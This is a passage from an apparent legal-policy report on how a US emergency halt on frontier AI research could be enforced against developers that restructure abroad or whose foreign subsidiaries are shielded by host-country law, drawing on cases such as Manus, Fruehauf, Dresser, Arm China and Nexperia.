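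The parent can prove only its own compliance, using copies of its notices, records of the accounts it closed and evidence that it withheld the key. Proving that the venture has stopped requires evidence from inside the venture's data centre. A contract can give independent auditors the right to enter, check the hashes and measure the computers' use, but if the partner keeps them out, the US government will need help from the government of Singapore. The parent could have avoided most of these problems by never sending the weights and letting the venture use the model on servers in Virginia. The partner might have refused those terms, since it would have been paying for a model that a foreign company could switch off at any time.

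## Foreign incorporation and corporate restructuring

The Singapore venture is hard to reach because a local partner owns most of it and the venture already has the weights. A developer that expects a strict law could put the rest of its research in the same position. It could redomicile (move its parent company abroad), sell most of a foreign laboratory, or license its weights to an independent foreign company. Its researchers could also resign and found a new company abroad.

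All four moves weaken the home state's legal control, but none removes it completely. Most also take longer than the hypothetical 90-day halt, so they are a greater threat to a law that Congress debates for a year than to an emergency order issued without warning.

### Four ways to leave

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Move | What the US government loses | What it keeps | Time | Main costs |
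|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redomiciling the parent | The top company's US nationality | US laboratories, citizen staff, American customers and technology | Six months to a year | Tax, a shareholder vote, new contracts |
| Selling most of a foreign laboratory | The ownership link | Citizen staff, American technology, any computing the parent supplies | Three to nine months | Control of the laboratory and most of its profits |
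| Licensing weights to a foreign company | Any link through shares or jobs | The technology's American origin and the terms of the licence | Days to weeks | A new competitor and a higher risk of theft |
| Staff resigning to found a company | The link to their old employer | The founders' citizenship, trade-secret law | Days to form the company, many months to catch up | Unvested shares, chips, new training data |

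An American developer that redomiciles normally forms a new company in, say, Ireland, and the developer's shareholders exchange their shares in the Delaware parent for shares in the Irish one. The Irish company is foreign under the incorporation test from its first day, even if the same people run it from the same San Francisco offices. But the Delaware company becomes an American subsidiary of the Irish parent and still owns the London laboratory, so an order to the Delaware company reaches London as before. To prevent this, the Irish parent has to buy the laboratory from the Delaware company, which may then owe tax on the gain. The group also still needs American customers, and a law that licenses the release of models, like the MONITOR Act, would apply to it wherever it was incorporated.

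Selling the laboratory is simpler, but the parent has to give up more than half of it, and the British government can veto the sale. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who buys more than 25 per cent of a British company doing certain kinds of AI work must notify the government first. An initial review takes up to 30 working days, and a full review takes at least another 30.

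Sellers tend to keep a stake just below the legal threshold. The 2024 statute that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business applies where owners from a hostile country hold at least 20 per cent. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* notes that ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the new joint venture. Congress wanted that sale, but a developer could use the same method to avoid a halt. A test of actual control would still cover some of these sales, for instance if the parent lent the buyer the money and kept an option to buy the laboratory back after the halt.

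Licensing is the fastest move because it only requires a contract and a file transfer. Since Commerce repealed its standing control on weights in November 2026, a developer could probably license a model to a company in a friendly country without an export licence, unless Commerce had sent it an is-informed letter. The US government would then have no shareholder or employee at the licensee to give orders to. But few developers would want to give their most valuable asset to a company they didn't control. If the licensee belonged to the developer's founders, prosecutors would have a good argument that the two companies were acting in concert.

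Resigning to found a foreign company cuts the most connections to US jurisdiction at once. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so a researcher can leave a San Francisco laboratory and register a British company the next day. But the researcher cannot legally take the weights or the training code, because the federal trade-secrets statute applies to theft abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or a company organized under US law. The founders therefore have to start again with what they remember. Three French researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 and released their first model that September. This was fast, but the model was far smaller than the leading ones, and a 90-day halt starting when the company was founded would have ended before the release.

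### A chain of two 60 per cent stakes

Suppose a parent holds 60 per cent of company Q, which holds 60 per cent of company R, and every share has one vote. The parent's economic share of R is 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). But the parent still controls R, because it elects Q's board, which casts Q's votes at R and so elects R's board.

| Test | How it deals with the chain | Does it cover R? |
|---|---|---|
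| More than 50% of economic value | Multiplies the stakes to get 36% | No |
| Iran sanctions | The parent controls Q, and through it R's board | Yes |
| Outbound investment rule | Credits a parent with all the votes its subsidiary holds, so the parent has 60% of R's votes | Yes |
| Corporate groups in the US tax rule on companies that move abroad | Asks at each step for more than 50% of both votes and value | Yes |
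| Affiliates rule, if the parent were on a Commerce list | Treats Q as listed too, and then counts all of its 60% | Yes |
| Ultimate-parent rule | Follows control up to the top company | Yes |

Tax Notes puts the threshold for the tax test at 50 per cent, lower than the 80 per cent that usually defines a corporate group. A drafter would miss R only by relying on economic shares. That mistake would matter more in a longer chain. If the chain had five successive 60 per cent stakes, the parent would control the last company while owning less than 8 per cent of its value.

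A developer can escape more easily by selling shares at the top of the chain. If the parent sells 11 per cent of Q, cutting its stake to 49 per cent, Q stops being its subsidiary under the outbound investment rule. R stops being one too, because the rule then multiplies the stakes and gives the parent only 29.4 per cent of R's votes. The Iran test would still cover both companies if the parent continued to choose Q's board, for example because thousands of small investors held the other 51 per cent and rarely voted.

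One owner can also hold most of a company's votes while another holds most of its value. In a voting trust, for example, shareholders transfer their votes to trustees but keep the dividends. If the US parent kept 90 per cent of the London laboratory's value but gave a Dutch foundation 60 per cent of the votes and the right to appoint the board, the outbound investment rule would no longer cover the laboratory, but the Iran rule would, because of the parent's share of the value. If the parent instead sold nearly all of the value but kept a special share with 51 per cent of the votes, both rules would cover the laboratory, but the tax test would not, because it requires a majority of both votes and value.

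*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that, under Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, its seven co-founders hold one share through a company, and that share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except board elections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Outside investors own much of the value but have almost no control. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so it is a US person whoever controls it. But if a British developer had the same structure, with American investors, British founders and trustees from several countries, it would be American by value and British by votes, and its nationality under a board test would depend on the trustees. Congress should therefore make votes, value and board power alternative tests, any one of which is enough.

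### How China reversed the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and programming with little human help. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, left China in 2025, but the Chinese government still reversed the company's sale to the American firm Meta in 2026.

Xiao Hong's team founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company followed in about 2023. Manus became famous after its launch in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the US Treasury looked into that investment.

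The company moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that the company took 40 core engineers with it and laid off the rest of its 120 employees. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that the move avoided American investment rules and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual revenue of over $100 million.

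Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to most reports. Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them and told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Chambers notes that the *Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance, not a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Because the founders were under investigation,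 they would probably have found even informal guidance hard to ignore.

On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. At the beginning of June, Meta cut off Manus employees' access to its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August a group of earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Manus deleted some of the data its users had created since Meta's announcement and was operating independently again by early September.

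### The legal basis and the word "project"

The commission used its power to review foreign investment for national security, under measures that took effect in 2021. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes this as the first time China had used the measures to undo a completed deal. Export controls would not have allowed China to do that. They were also less suitable because, as Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) points out, China's list of restricted technologies had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. The security review needs no such entry because it covers "important information technology" and "key technologies" in general. Its decisions are final, so neither Meta nor Manus could appeal.

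The main legal difficulty was that an American company had bought a Singaporean one, while the review law covers investment *within China*, made "directly or indirectly". The order was a single sentence without reasons, so lawyers have had to guess how the commission dealt with this. Chambers suggests that the commission treated Manus as one continuing project that Chinese engineers had started in Beijing and later moved to Singapore. On this view, the product and the core team stayed much the same while the legal owner changed, so Meta had indirectly invested in a Chinese project.

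The main evidence is that the order, in Chambers' translation, prohibited the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project" without naming a company. O'Melveny also takes this as a sign that the commission was looking past the corporate structure. But Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the official news agency's English version, refers to foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project", where the project is the deal itself. If that translation is right, "project" may just be official language for a transaction. The commission must still have looked past Manus's Singapore incorporation to claim authority over the sale, but its wording is weak evidence of how it did so.

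The company Meta bought was Singaporean under the *Barcelona Traction* rule. China's claim depended on where people had developed the technology, so it was closer to item-based jurisdiction than to the nationality principle. The claim was also less certain than one based on an American export control, because the Chinese government never identified the technology or the rule that connected it to China.

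### Why Meta and Manus complied

Morgan Lewis lists three kinds of leverage China can have over a company that has left: the buyer's business in China, the founders' personal and family ties there, and any staff, data or customers the company still has in the country. In the Manus case, the buyer was Meta, which earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, around a tenth of its revenue. The founders were in Beijing when officials told them not to leave. Several of the investors also do much of their business in China, which gave them a strong reason to help with the buyback.

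Neither Meta nor the commission has explained which of these mattered most. Morgan Lewis concludes that China's power to enforce such an order depends on how many ties to China remain, and the case supports this. If the founders had stayed in Singapore and the buyer had sold nothing in China, the commission could have issued the same order, but it would have had much less effect.

The order only partly restored Manus to its position before the sale to Meta. Tencent took over the stake of Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, so Manus now has more Chinese ownership than it had before the sale. Meta's engineers also retain what they learned about the product. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) says that by October Manus had raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. It also cites a report that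 Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China.

The Manus case shows that a government can reverse a change of ownership, which is easier than stopping research. Manus's engineers in Singapore could keep working throughout, and Beijing did not order them to stop or come home. Manus also had no model weights of its own for Beijing to recover, because it ran on Western companies' models. A government trying to halt a developer that had moved its own model abroad would need its leverage to work in days. The Manus order came almost four months after the deal, and the parties took about four more months to carry it out.

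The United States would have stronger leverage over an American developer that moved to Ireland. The developer would still need American chips and customers, many of its investors would be American, and its executives would probably have homes and families in California.

### Testing the counter-measures

Governments have tried four measures against restructuring. The table compares how well each would work if Congress wrote it into a halt law.

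| Measure | Redomiciling | Sale of a laboratory | Licensing weights | Resignations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters or ultimate-parent rule | Works if the managers stay | Fails once another owner has control | Fails | Fails |
| Review before a transfer | Works | Works | Works | Works only if it covers individuals |
| Look-back period | Works | Works, with a weaker claim over the buyer | Works, with a weaker claim over the licensee | Works for citizens, less well for others |
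| Tax law's 60% and 80% rules | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A headquarters rule still applies to a developer that redomiciles to Ireland only on paper. To escape it, the developer has to move the people who run the company, and they may refuse. The rule needs a clear definition of headquarters, because a company with executives in Dublin, most of its researchers in San Francisco and board meetings by video could argue for whichever city suited it. Congress could treat a developer as headquartered in the United States if either most of its senior managers or most of its research staff work there.

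China adopted the broadest review of transfers, the Regulation on Outbound Investment, in June 2026, a month after the Manus order. The regulation took effect on 1 July. It covers companies and individuals who live in China, such as founders, so it relies more on presence than on nationality. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that it may cover even a foreign founder who has to spend time in China to run the business.

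The regulation closes several of the gaps Manus had used. Officials can review foreign investments, and later transfers or sales of foreign assets, if these may affect national security. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* interprets this as covering restructurings entirely outside China. The regulation also bars investors from moving restricted technology by sending engineers abroad or training people there. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) adds that the rules cover licensing and staff transfers even if nobody buys shares.

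The rule on engineers, which the Jerusalem Post describes as aimed at moves like Manus's, applies only to technology whose export China already prohibits or restricts. In May, China's list of such technology still had no specific entry for AI agents. Under that list, Manus could perhaps have argued that its engineers took no restricted technology to Singapore. The general security review would be more likely than this rule to stop a similar move today.

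The fines are modest for a large company, at 0.1 to 1 per cent of the investment, or $2 million to $20 million on a deal the size of Manus's. Investors will worry more that officials can order them to sell their shares after the deal has closed. Officials can also ban a company from investing abroad for up to three years.

Congress could require developers to notify Commerce 60 days before they move a laboratory abroad, or sell control of one or license advanced weights to a foreign company. Commerce could then attach conditions, such as a contract clause that binds the buyer to any future halt. This would be a manageable burden for a few large developers, since they rarely make such transfers. Congress could not easily extend the requirement to staff who resign, because Americans have a constitutional right to travel and can generally leave a job when they like.

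A look-back period covers transfers that happened before officials noticed them. A halt law could bind any company that had received a developer's weights or a whole research team in the previous two years. The FRONTIER Act's July text already covers successors and models derived from a restricted model, but it sets no look-back period. A look-back rule is easy to justify when the buyer knew that a halt was likely. It is harder to justify when an independent foreign company bought a laboratory in good faith 18 months earlier, because neither nationality nor territory connects that company to the United States.

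### What tax law does about companies that leave

American tax law offers the most precise rule against redomiciling. For decades some US companies carried out inversions, in which they put a foreign parent on top of the group to reduce their taxes. Section 7874 of the tax code applies to plans completed after 4 March 2003. It asks what share of the new foreign parent belongs to the old company's shareholders because of the shares they held before:

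- At 80 per cent or more, the foreign parent counts as an American company for all tax purposes, as the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2006) explains.
- From 60 to just under 80 per cent, the parent counts as foreign, but for about ten years the American company cannot use losses and deductions to avoid tax on certain gains, including those from licensing its technology to foreign affiliates.
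- Below 60 per cent, the section does not apply.

The calculation uses either votes or value, so a company cannot easily avoid the rule by issuing a special class of shares. Groups with substantial business in the new country are exempt. Treasury regulations generally require at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets and income to be there. The hypothetical developer's 200 people in London would meet the staff requirement only if the whole group had 800 employees or fewer.

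If a developer worth $300 billion merges with an Irish company worth $50 billion and pays entirely in shares, the developer's shareholders end up with about 86 per cent of the new parent, which US tax law treats as American. If the Irish company is worth $100 billion, they end up with 75 per cent, and the ten-year limits apply. To get below 60 per cent, the developer has to find a partner worth more than $200 billion. Few such companies exist, and their shareholders would want a large say in how the developer was run. Selling new shares for cash is not an easy alternative, because the rules disregard many shares that the foreign parent issues for cash as part of the same plan.

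Section 7874's middle band would hurt an AI developer more than an ordinary company. Leading developers have built up large losses by spending far more than they earn. Those losses would normally cancel the tax on moving their technology abroad, but under section 7874 the developers would have to pay it.

The rule can stop a deal. In 2015 the drug company Pfizer agreed to a $160 billion merger with Allergan, which was incorporated in Ireland. Pfizer's shareholders were to own 56 per cent of the combined company, which was below the threshold. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would ignore shares that a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. Allergan had grown through such purchases, so Pfizer's shareholders would have been counted as owning a larger percentage. The companies cancelled the merger two days later and blamed the change.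 The timing leaves little doubt that the change ended this merger, but one deal isn't enough to measure the effect on all the companies that considered leaving.

Section 7874 would not help enforce a halt, because it treats a company as American only for tax purposes. A developer that moved to Ireland could owe American taxes and still be a foreign person under export and sanctions law. Congress could provide that a foreign company remains bound by the halt law if the owners of a former American developer hold at least 60 per cent of it. A single threshold, without section 7874's 80 per cent tier, makes sense for safety because the government needs a yes or no answer about who must stop.

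### Have AI developers moved because of regulation?

Manus moved at least partly because of regulation. Other Chinese founders did the same, often under pressure from their investors. Morgan Lewis describes American funds that would invest only if a start-up closed its Chinese company, moved its main staff and stopped serving Chinese customers. The social media company TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein had also set up headquarters in Singapore, but Gordon points out that this did not prevent an American ban on TikTok or get Shein a New York listing.

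*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Chinese start-ups dropped plans to move abroad after the Manus order. Some began to move their legal structure home. Moonshot AI has its main operations in Beijing but had long held them through a company in the Cayman Islands. In May 2026 it told shareholders that it would dismantle this structure. Moonshot wanted to list its shares in Hong Kong and needed approval from officials, who had made clear they were unlikely to grant an exemption, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*.

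StepFun, a Shanghai developer, made the same choice because state investors had put so much money into it, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. The same report warns that reversing these structures may be too expensive for some companies. In both cases, access to capital influenced the company's decision to move back onshore more than any threat of punishment did.

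American developers have threatened to leave jurisdictions over regulation but have so far stayed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's reorganisation. OpenAI denied any such plan, and the state's attorney general approved the reorganisation that October after securing the company's commitment to stay in California.

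The first threat was to withdraw a service from a foreign market, and the second would at most have moved OpenAI to another US state, so neither involved giving up American nationality. No leading American developer appears to have moved its parent company abroad to avoid regulation. This is only weak evidence about how developers would react to a halt, because no federal law has yet restricted their research enough to make leaving worthwhile.

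Developers also have practical reasons to stay. Their data centres took years to build and depend on local power supplies, and a new site abroad would need chips that the US government can refuse to license. Some researchers with children in Californian schools would refuse to move abroad. As models take over more of the research, a developer may be able to move with only a small team, as Manus did with 40 engineers, but it would still need somewhere to run the models.

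New companies face few of these costs. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the start now, and American founders could do the same if Congress passed a strict law. A company that British founders start in London with British money has never been American, so none of the four measures applies to it. The US government would have to act through any Americans the company hired, the American chips it used, or the British government.

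## When the host country resists the order

The British government might also take the laboratory's side. In the hypothetical halt, the US government can fine the Delaware parent, prosecute its executives and send inspectors into its offices. The parent holds all the votes in the UK subsidiary and can tell it to stop. But British police control access to the subsidiary's building, British law binds its local directors, and British courts would settle any dispute about who runs it. A US order enforced through the parent therefore depends on Britain not obstructing it.

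### Fruehauf, Sensor and Dresser

In 1964 the French lorry maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France and planned to export them to China, which was under an American embargo. American shareholders linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France. When US officials began to investigate, the Fruehauf group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to accept the cancellation and threatened to sue.

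The company's French directors, a minority on the board, went to court to save the contract. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of Fruehauf-France's exports, cancellation could have cost more than five million francs in damages, and over 600 French employees would have lost their jobs if the company had collapsed. The commercial court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and perform the contract, and in 1965 the Paris appeal court upheld this. The judges weighed the interests of the American shareholders against the jobs, as Li explains, and did not rely on international law. The US Treasury then dropped the matter because the French court had taken control of the company away from its American owner.

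The next big conflict came in 1982 over President Reagan's ban on supplies for the Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company whose owner was in Houston, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones (instruments that detect vibrations in the ground) for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor said the American rules prevented delivery, and the buyer sued in The Hague.

The Dutch court rejected every possible ground for American jurisdiction. Sensor was Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries used the same test. The sale did not threaten American security in the way the protective principle requires, and it had no direct effect in the United States. The court ordered Sensor to deliver, with a fine for each day of delay. Li notes that few European judgments on American sanctions have rested openly on international law, as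 this one did.

The French government acted without waiting for a lawsuit. Dresser Industries of Dallas had told its French subsidiary to stop work on compressors for the pipeline. In August 1982 the government requisitioned the subsidiary's services, which made delivery a legal duty, and the first three compressors left Le Havre by ship within days. The US Commerce Department immediately banned the supply of American goods and technology to Dresser France, which lost access to technical data on the group's computer in Pittsburgh. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November, after the allies agreed to work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet Union, and Commerce withdrew its ban.

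Each government in the Dresser case got what it wanted on its own territory. France got the compressors delivered, and the United States cut off Dresser France's access to the data. A London laboratory that could use the model only through servers in Virginia would be equally exposed.

### The European blocking statute

France had to issue an order to one company, but a blocking statute forbids people and companies in a country to obey specified foreign laws or orders, so a subsidiary can know its duty in advance. The EU adopted its version, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. EU companies may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, "actively or by deliberate omission", and can sue to recover losses that those laws cause them. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws. The European Commission can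 let a company comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

The regulation applies to an American group's separate European subsidiary but not to a branch. It would not apply to an AI halt until the Commission added the American law to the annex. When the Commission updated the annex in 2018, the change took two months to come into force, a delay that would last most of a 90-day halt.

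The leading judgment is *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). In November 2018, days after the United States restored sanctions on the bank, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch without giving a reason. Telekom's group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on complying with listed laws applies even if no American official has contacted the company. A company may still end a contract without explaining itself, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason.

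A national court can then cancel the termination, but it must first consider whether this would cause the company disproportionate losses. It should also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply with American law. The termination might therefore stand if the company would lose its American business by obeying European law.

If the hypothetical laboratory were in Paris and the halt were on the list, the laboratory could still close a project because it cost too much. But if it did so the day after an American order, it would struggle to prove that the order was not the reason. Asking for permission to obey the order would be safer. Obeying without permission would probably not cost much, since member states set their own penalties and Germany's maximum is €500,000.

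### China's Decree 835

China's newest blocking law, State Council Decree 835, has heavier penalties. The decree is dated 7 April 2026, and the government published it on 13 April. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* gives 7 April as the date of both issue and effect, while Reed Smith gives 13 April. The regulations take effect upon publication, according to China Daily's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), so companies probably had to obey them from 13 April.

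China's Ministry of Justice first works with other departments to decide whether a foreign measure is unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, officials consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has a sufficient link with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and companies. They may also consider "other factors", which gives them broad discretion. Once they identify a measure as unlawful, nobody may carry it out or help to do so.

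Debevoise's *China's new blocking and supply chain regulations* (2026) interprets this ban as covering foreigners too. Only Chinese citizens and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, can apply for an exemption. The table shows the other tools and the separate blocking order that China's Commerce Ministry can issue under rules from 2021.

| Tool | Whom it targets | Main consequences | Known use |
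|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition order (Decree 835) | A named person or organisation | For violations, limits on trade, data transfers, public contracts and travel, and fines | None when CMS wrote, after 19 August 2026 |
| Malicious Entity List (Decree 835) | Foreigners who promote or take part in the foreign measure, and companies they control or help to run | Frozen assets, visa bans, bans on trade and investment | None when CMS wrote |
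| Right to sue (Decree 835) | Anyone who carries out the measure and harms a Chinese citizen or company | A court order to stop, and compensation | No decided case known |
| Blocking order (2021 rules) | People and companies in China generally | For violations, a warning, an order to correct the conduct, and fines | First order on 2 May 2026 |

The Commerce Ministry issued that first blocking order under the older rules, not Decree 835, as Reed Smith notes, although the order came less than three weeks after the decree was published. It forbade Chinese citizens and companies to recognise or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese petrochemical companies, which the United States had accused of dealing in Iranian oil.

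The Ministry of Justice has used Decree 835 itself in two cases, both about EU investigations into foreign subsidies. The first determination, on 15 May, concerned the security-equipment company Nuctech, and the second, on 19 August, the online retailer JD.com. CMS notes that the second was aimed at demands for information about activities inside China, not at stopping the EU's investigation. It did not specify which demands went too far.

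Suppose an American developer had a research company in Beijing. If the ministry identified the American order to halt work as unlawful, that company would need an exemption to comply legally. The American parent could be put on the Malicious Entity List for passing the order on, and a Chinese partner could sue for its losses with the "guidance and support" that China's State Council promises.

If the ministry took as long as it did over JD.com, it might act too late to matter. The EU announced the JD.com investigation in May, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026), and the ministry's determination came about three months later. But the decree sets no minimum period, and a parent company would worry about the list from the first day.

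The US government has warned companies about these laws. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reports that three American agencies issued an advisory on 30 November about Chinese laws and regulations introduced that year. China's Commerce Ministry replied that its measures were defensive and targeted no particular country.

### When local managers stop obeying

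Local managers can also defy a parent company where no blocking statute applies. In 2018 the British chip designer Arm sold 51 per cent of its Chinese business to local investors. In June 2020 the joint venture's board voted seven to one to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, whom Arm accused of conflicts of interest over an investment business. Wu refused to leave and ran the company for almost two more years.

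Wu could do this because he was the company's registered legal representative, who can act in its name, and he held its seals. In China a company's seal serves much the same purpose as a signature does elsewhere, and banks and government offices ask for it. The board needed the seals and registration papers to replace him officially, and he would not hand them over. Arm's votes on the board had little effect until April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen acted on them by registering a new legal representative, which ended the dispute.

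The conflict at Nexperia is bigger and is continuing. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and other products. It is headquartered in the Netherlands and has factories in several countries. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister ordered Nexperia and 30 related entities not to change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*.

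In October the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and put almost all of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stresses that members of Nexperia's own board had asked for these measures and that the government did not make the decision.

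China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain goods, starting on 4 October. The Chinese unit then told its employees that they could refuse any outside instruction that the unit's legal representative had not authorised, even one sent through Outlook or Teams (The Standard, *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*). In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia's headquarters accused the Chinese entities of misusing the company seals, refusing to pay for wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), and telling customers to pay into new bank accounts.

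The Dutch minister suspended his order that November, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The court found that a rift had opened between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company, and that production had suffered severe damage.

Headquarters' main leverage was the supply of wafers from Europe, but the Chinese unit started looking for other sources in late 2025. By September 2026 it had largely rebuilt its supply chain, its head told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Headquarters needed the unit's Dongguan plant at least as much as the plant needed it, because the plant had handled about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments before the dispute.

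Courts in both countries have since deepened the split. In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, including Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, until August 2029. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech is also seeking 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others for carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" imposed by the Dutch side. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 uses the same phrase and creates its own right to sue. Nexperia has sued Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

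On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials the court appointed to run Nexperia now accept that the Chinese subsidiaries are in effect separate and controlled by Wingtech. These officials are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

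The Chinese managers had advantages that managers in London would lack. Their group's ultimate owner supported them against the Dutch headquarters, whereas the hypothetical UK subsidiary has no owner above the American parent. An English company also doesn't need a seal. The parent can replace the directors and record the change in the public register of companies. In an AI laboratory, the nearest equivalent to Wu's seals is the administrator's password for the Norwegian servers. A parent that has its own copy of the password, or the key to the weights, is much less likely to lose control of its subsidiary as Arm did.

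The Singapore venture resembles Arm China more closely because it has a local majority owner. If its managers ignored the halt, the parent would have to go to the Singapore authorities, which might not decide within 90 days.

### A company under two commands

American judges often face these conflicts when they order a company to produce documents that a foreign law forbids it to release. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to treat a French blocking law as an automatic excuse. Judges consider how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether it is available another way, and how much each country's interests would suffer. Many also consider the company's good faith and the penalty it faces abroad. If the order were to halt dangerous research, the American interest would be very strong, and a company would need more than an old, unenforced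 foreign statute to excuse its refusal.

A company may also plead foreign compulsion, the defence that another state's law forced it to break American law. Under the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a court may excuse the violation or reduce the penalty if the company would probably suffer severe sanctions abroad and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The defence worked in *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), an antitrust case, because Venezuela had forbidden oil companies to supply the refinery that sued them. It failed in *United States v. Brodie* (2001), in which executives of an American group faced charges over sales to Cuba by its foreign companies. British and Canadian law forbade the companies to obey the American embargo but did not require anyone to trade with Cuba.

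On that reasoning, a French-style requisition of the laboratory would give the parent a much better defence than a blocking statute would. The good-faith condition would also matter, because a developer that disliked the halt could quietly ask a friendly foreign minister to order its laboratory to continue, and then tell the American court that it had no choice. A court that found evidence of such a request should reject the defence.

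If a company still refuses, a court can fine it for contempt until it obeys. In 1982 a New York grand jury conducting a tax investigation demanded documents from Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader. The company argued that Swiss law protected the documents, and the judge imposed a fine of $50,000 a day. The company then sold its American subsidiary, but the courts treated the sale as a trick. In August 1983 the Swiss authorities seized documents to keep them in Switzerland, but the fines continued. The company had paid about $21 million by the time it pleaded guilty in October 1984.

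The fines cost the company a lot of money but did not get all the documents out of Switzerland. A court also won't fine a company for contempt if the company cannot comply. The Delaware parent would have to prove that it had tried everything, and it could not rely on an obstacle it had created itself, such as giving London the only password a week earlier.

Companies in these disputes usually fear losing their largest market most. Fines of $10 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act's July text, would total $900 million over the full 90 days. A developer with American sales of $40 billion a year would take in about $9.9 billion in the same period, so it could afford the fine but not exclusion from the market. Li reports that foreign banks have paid hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to settle American sanctions cases without challenging US jurisdiction in court, presumably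 because they feared losing access to the American financial market. A German fine of €500,000 is minor compared with losing that access.

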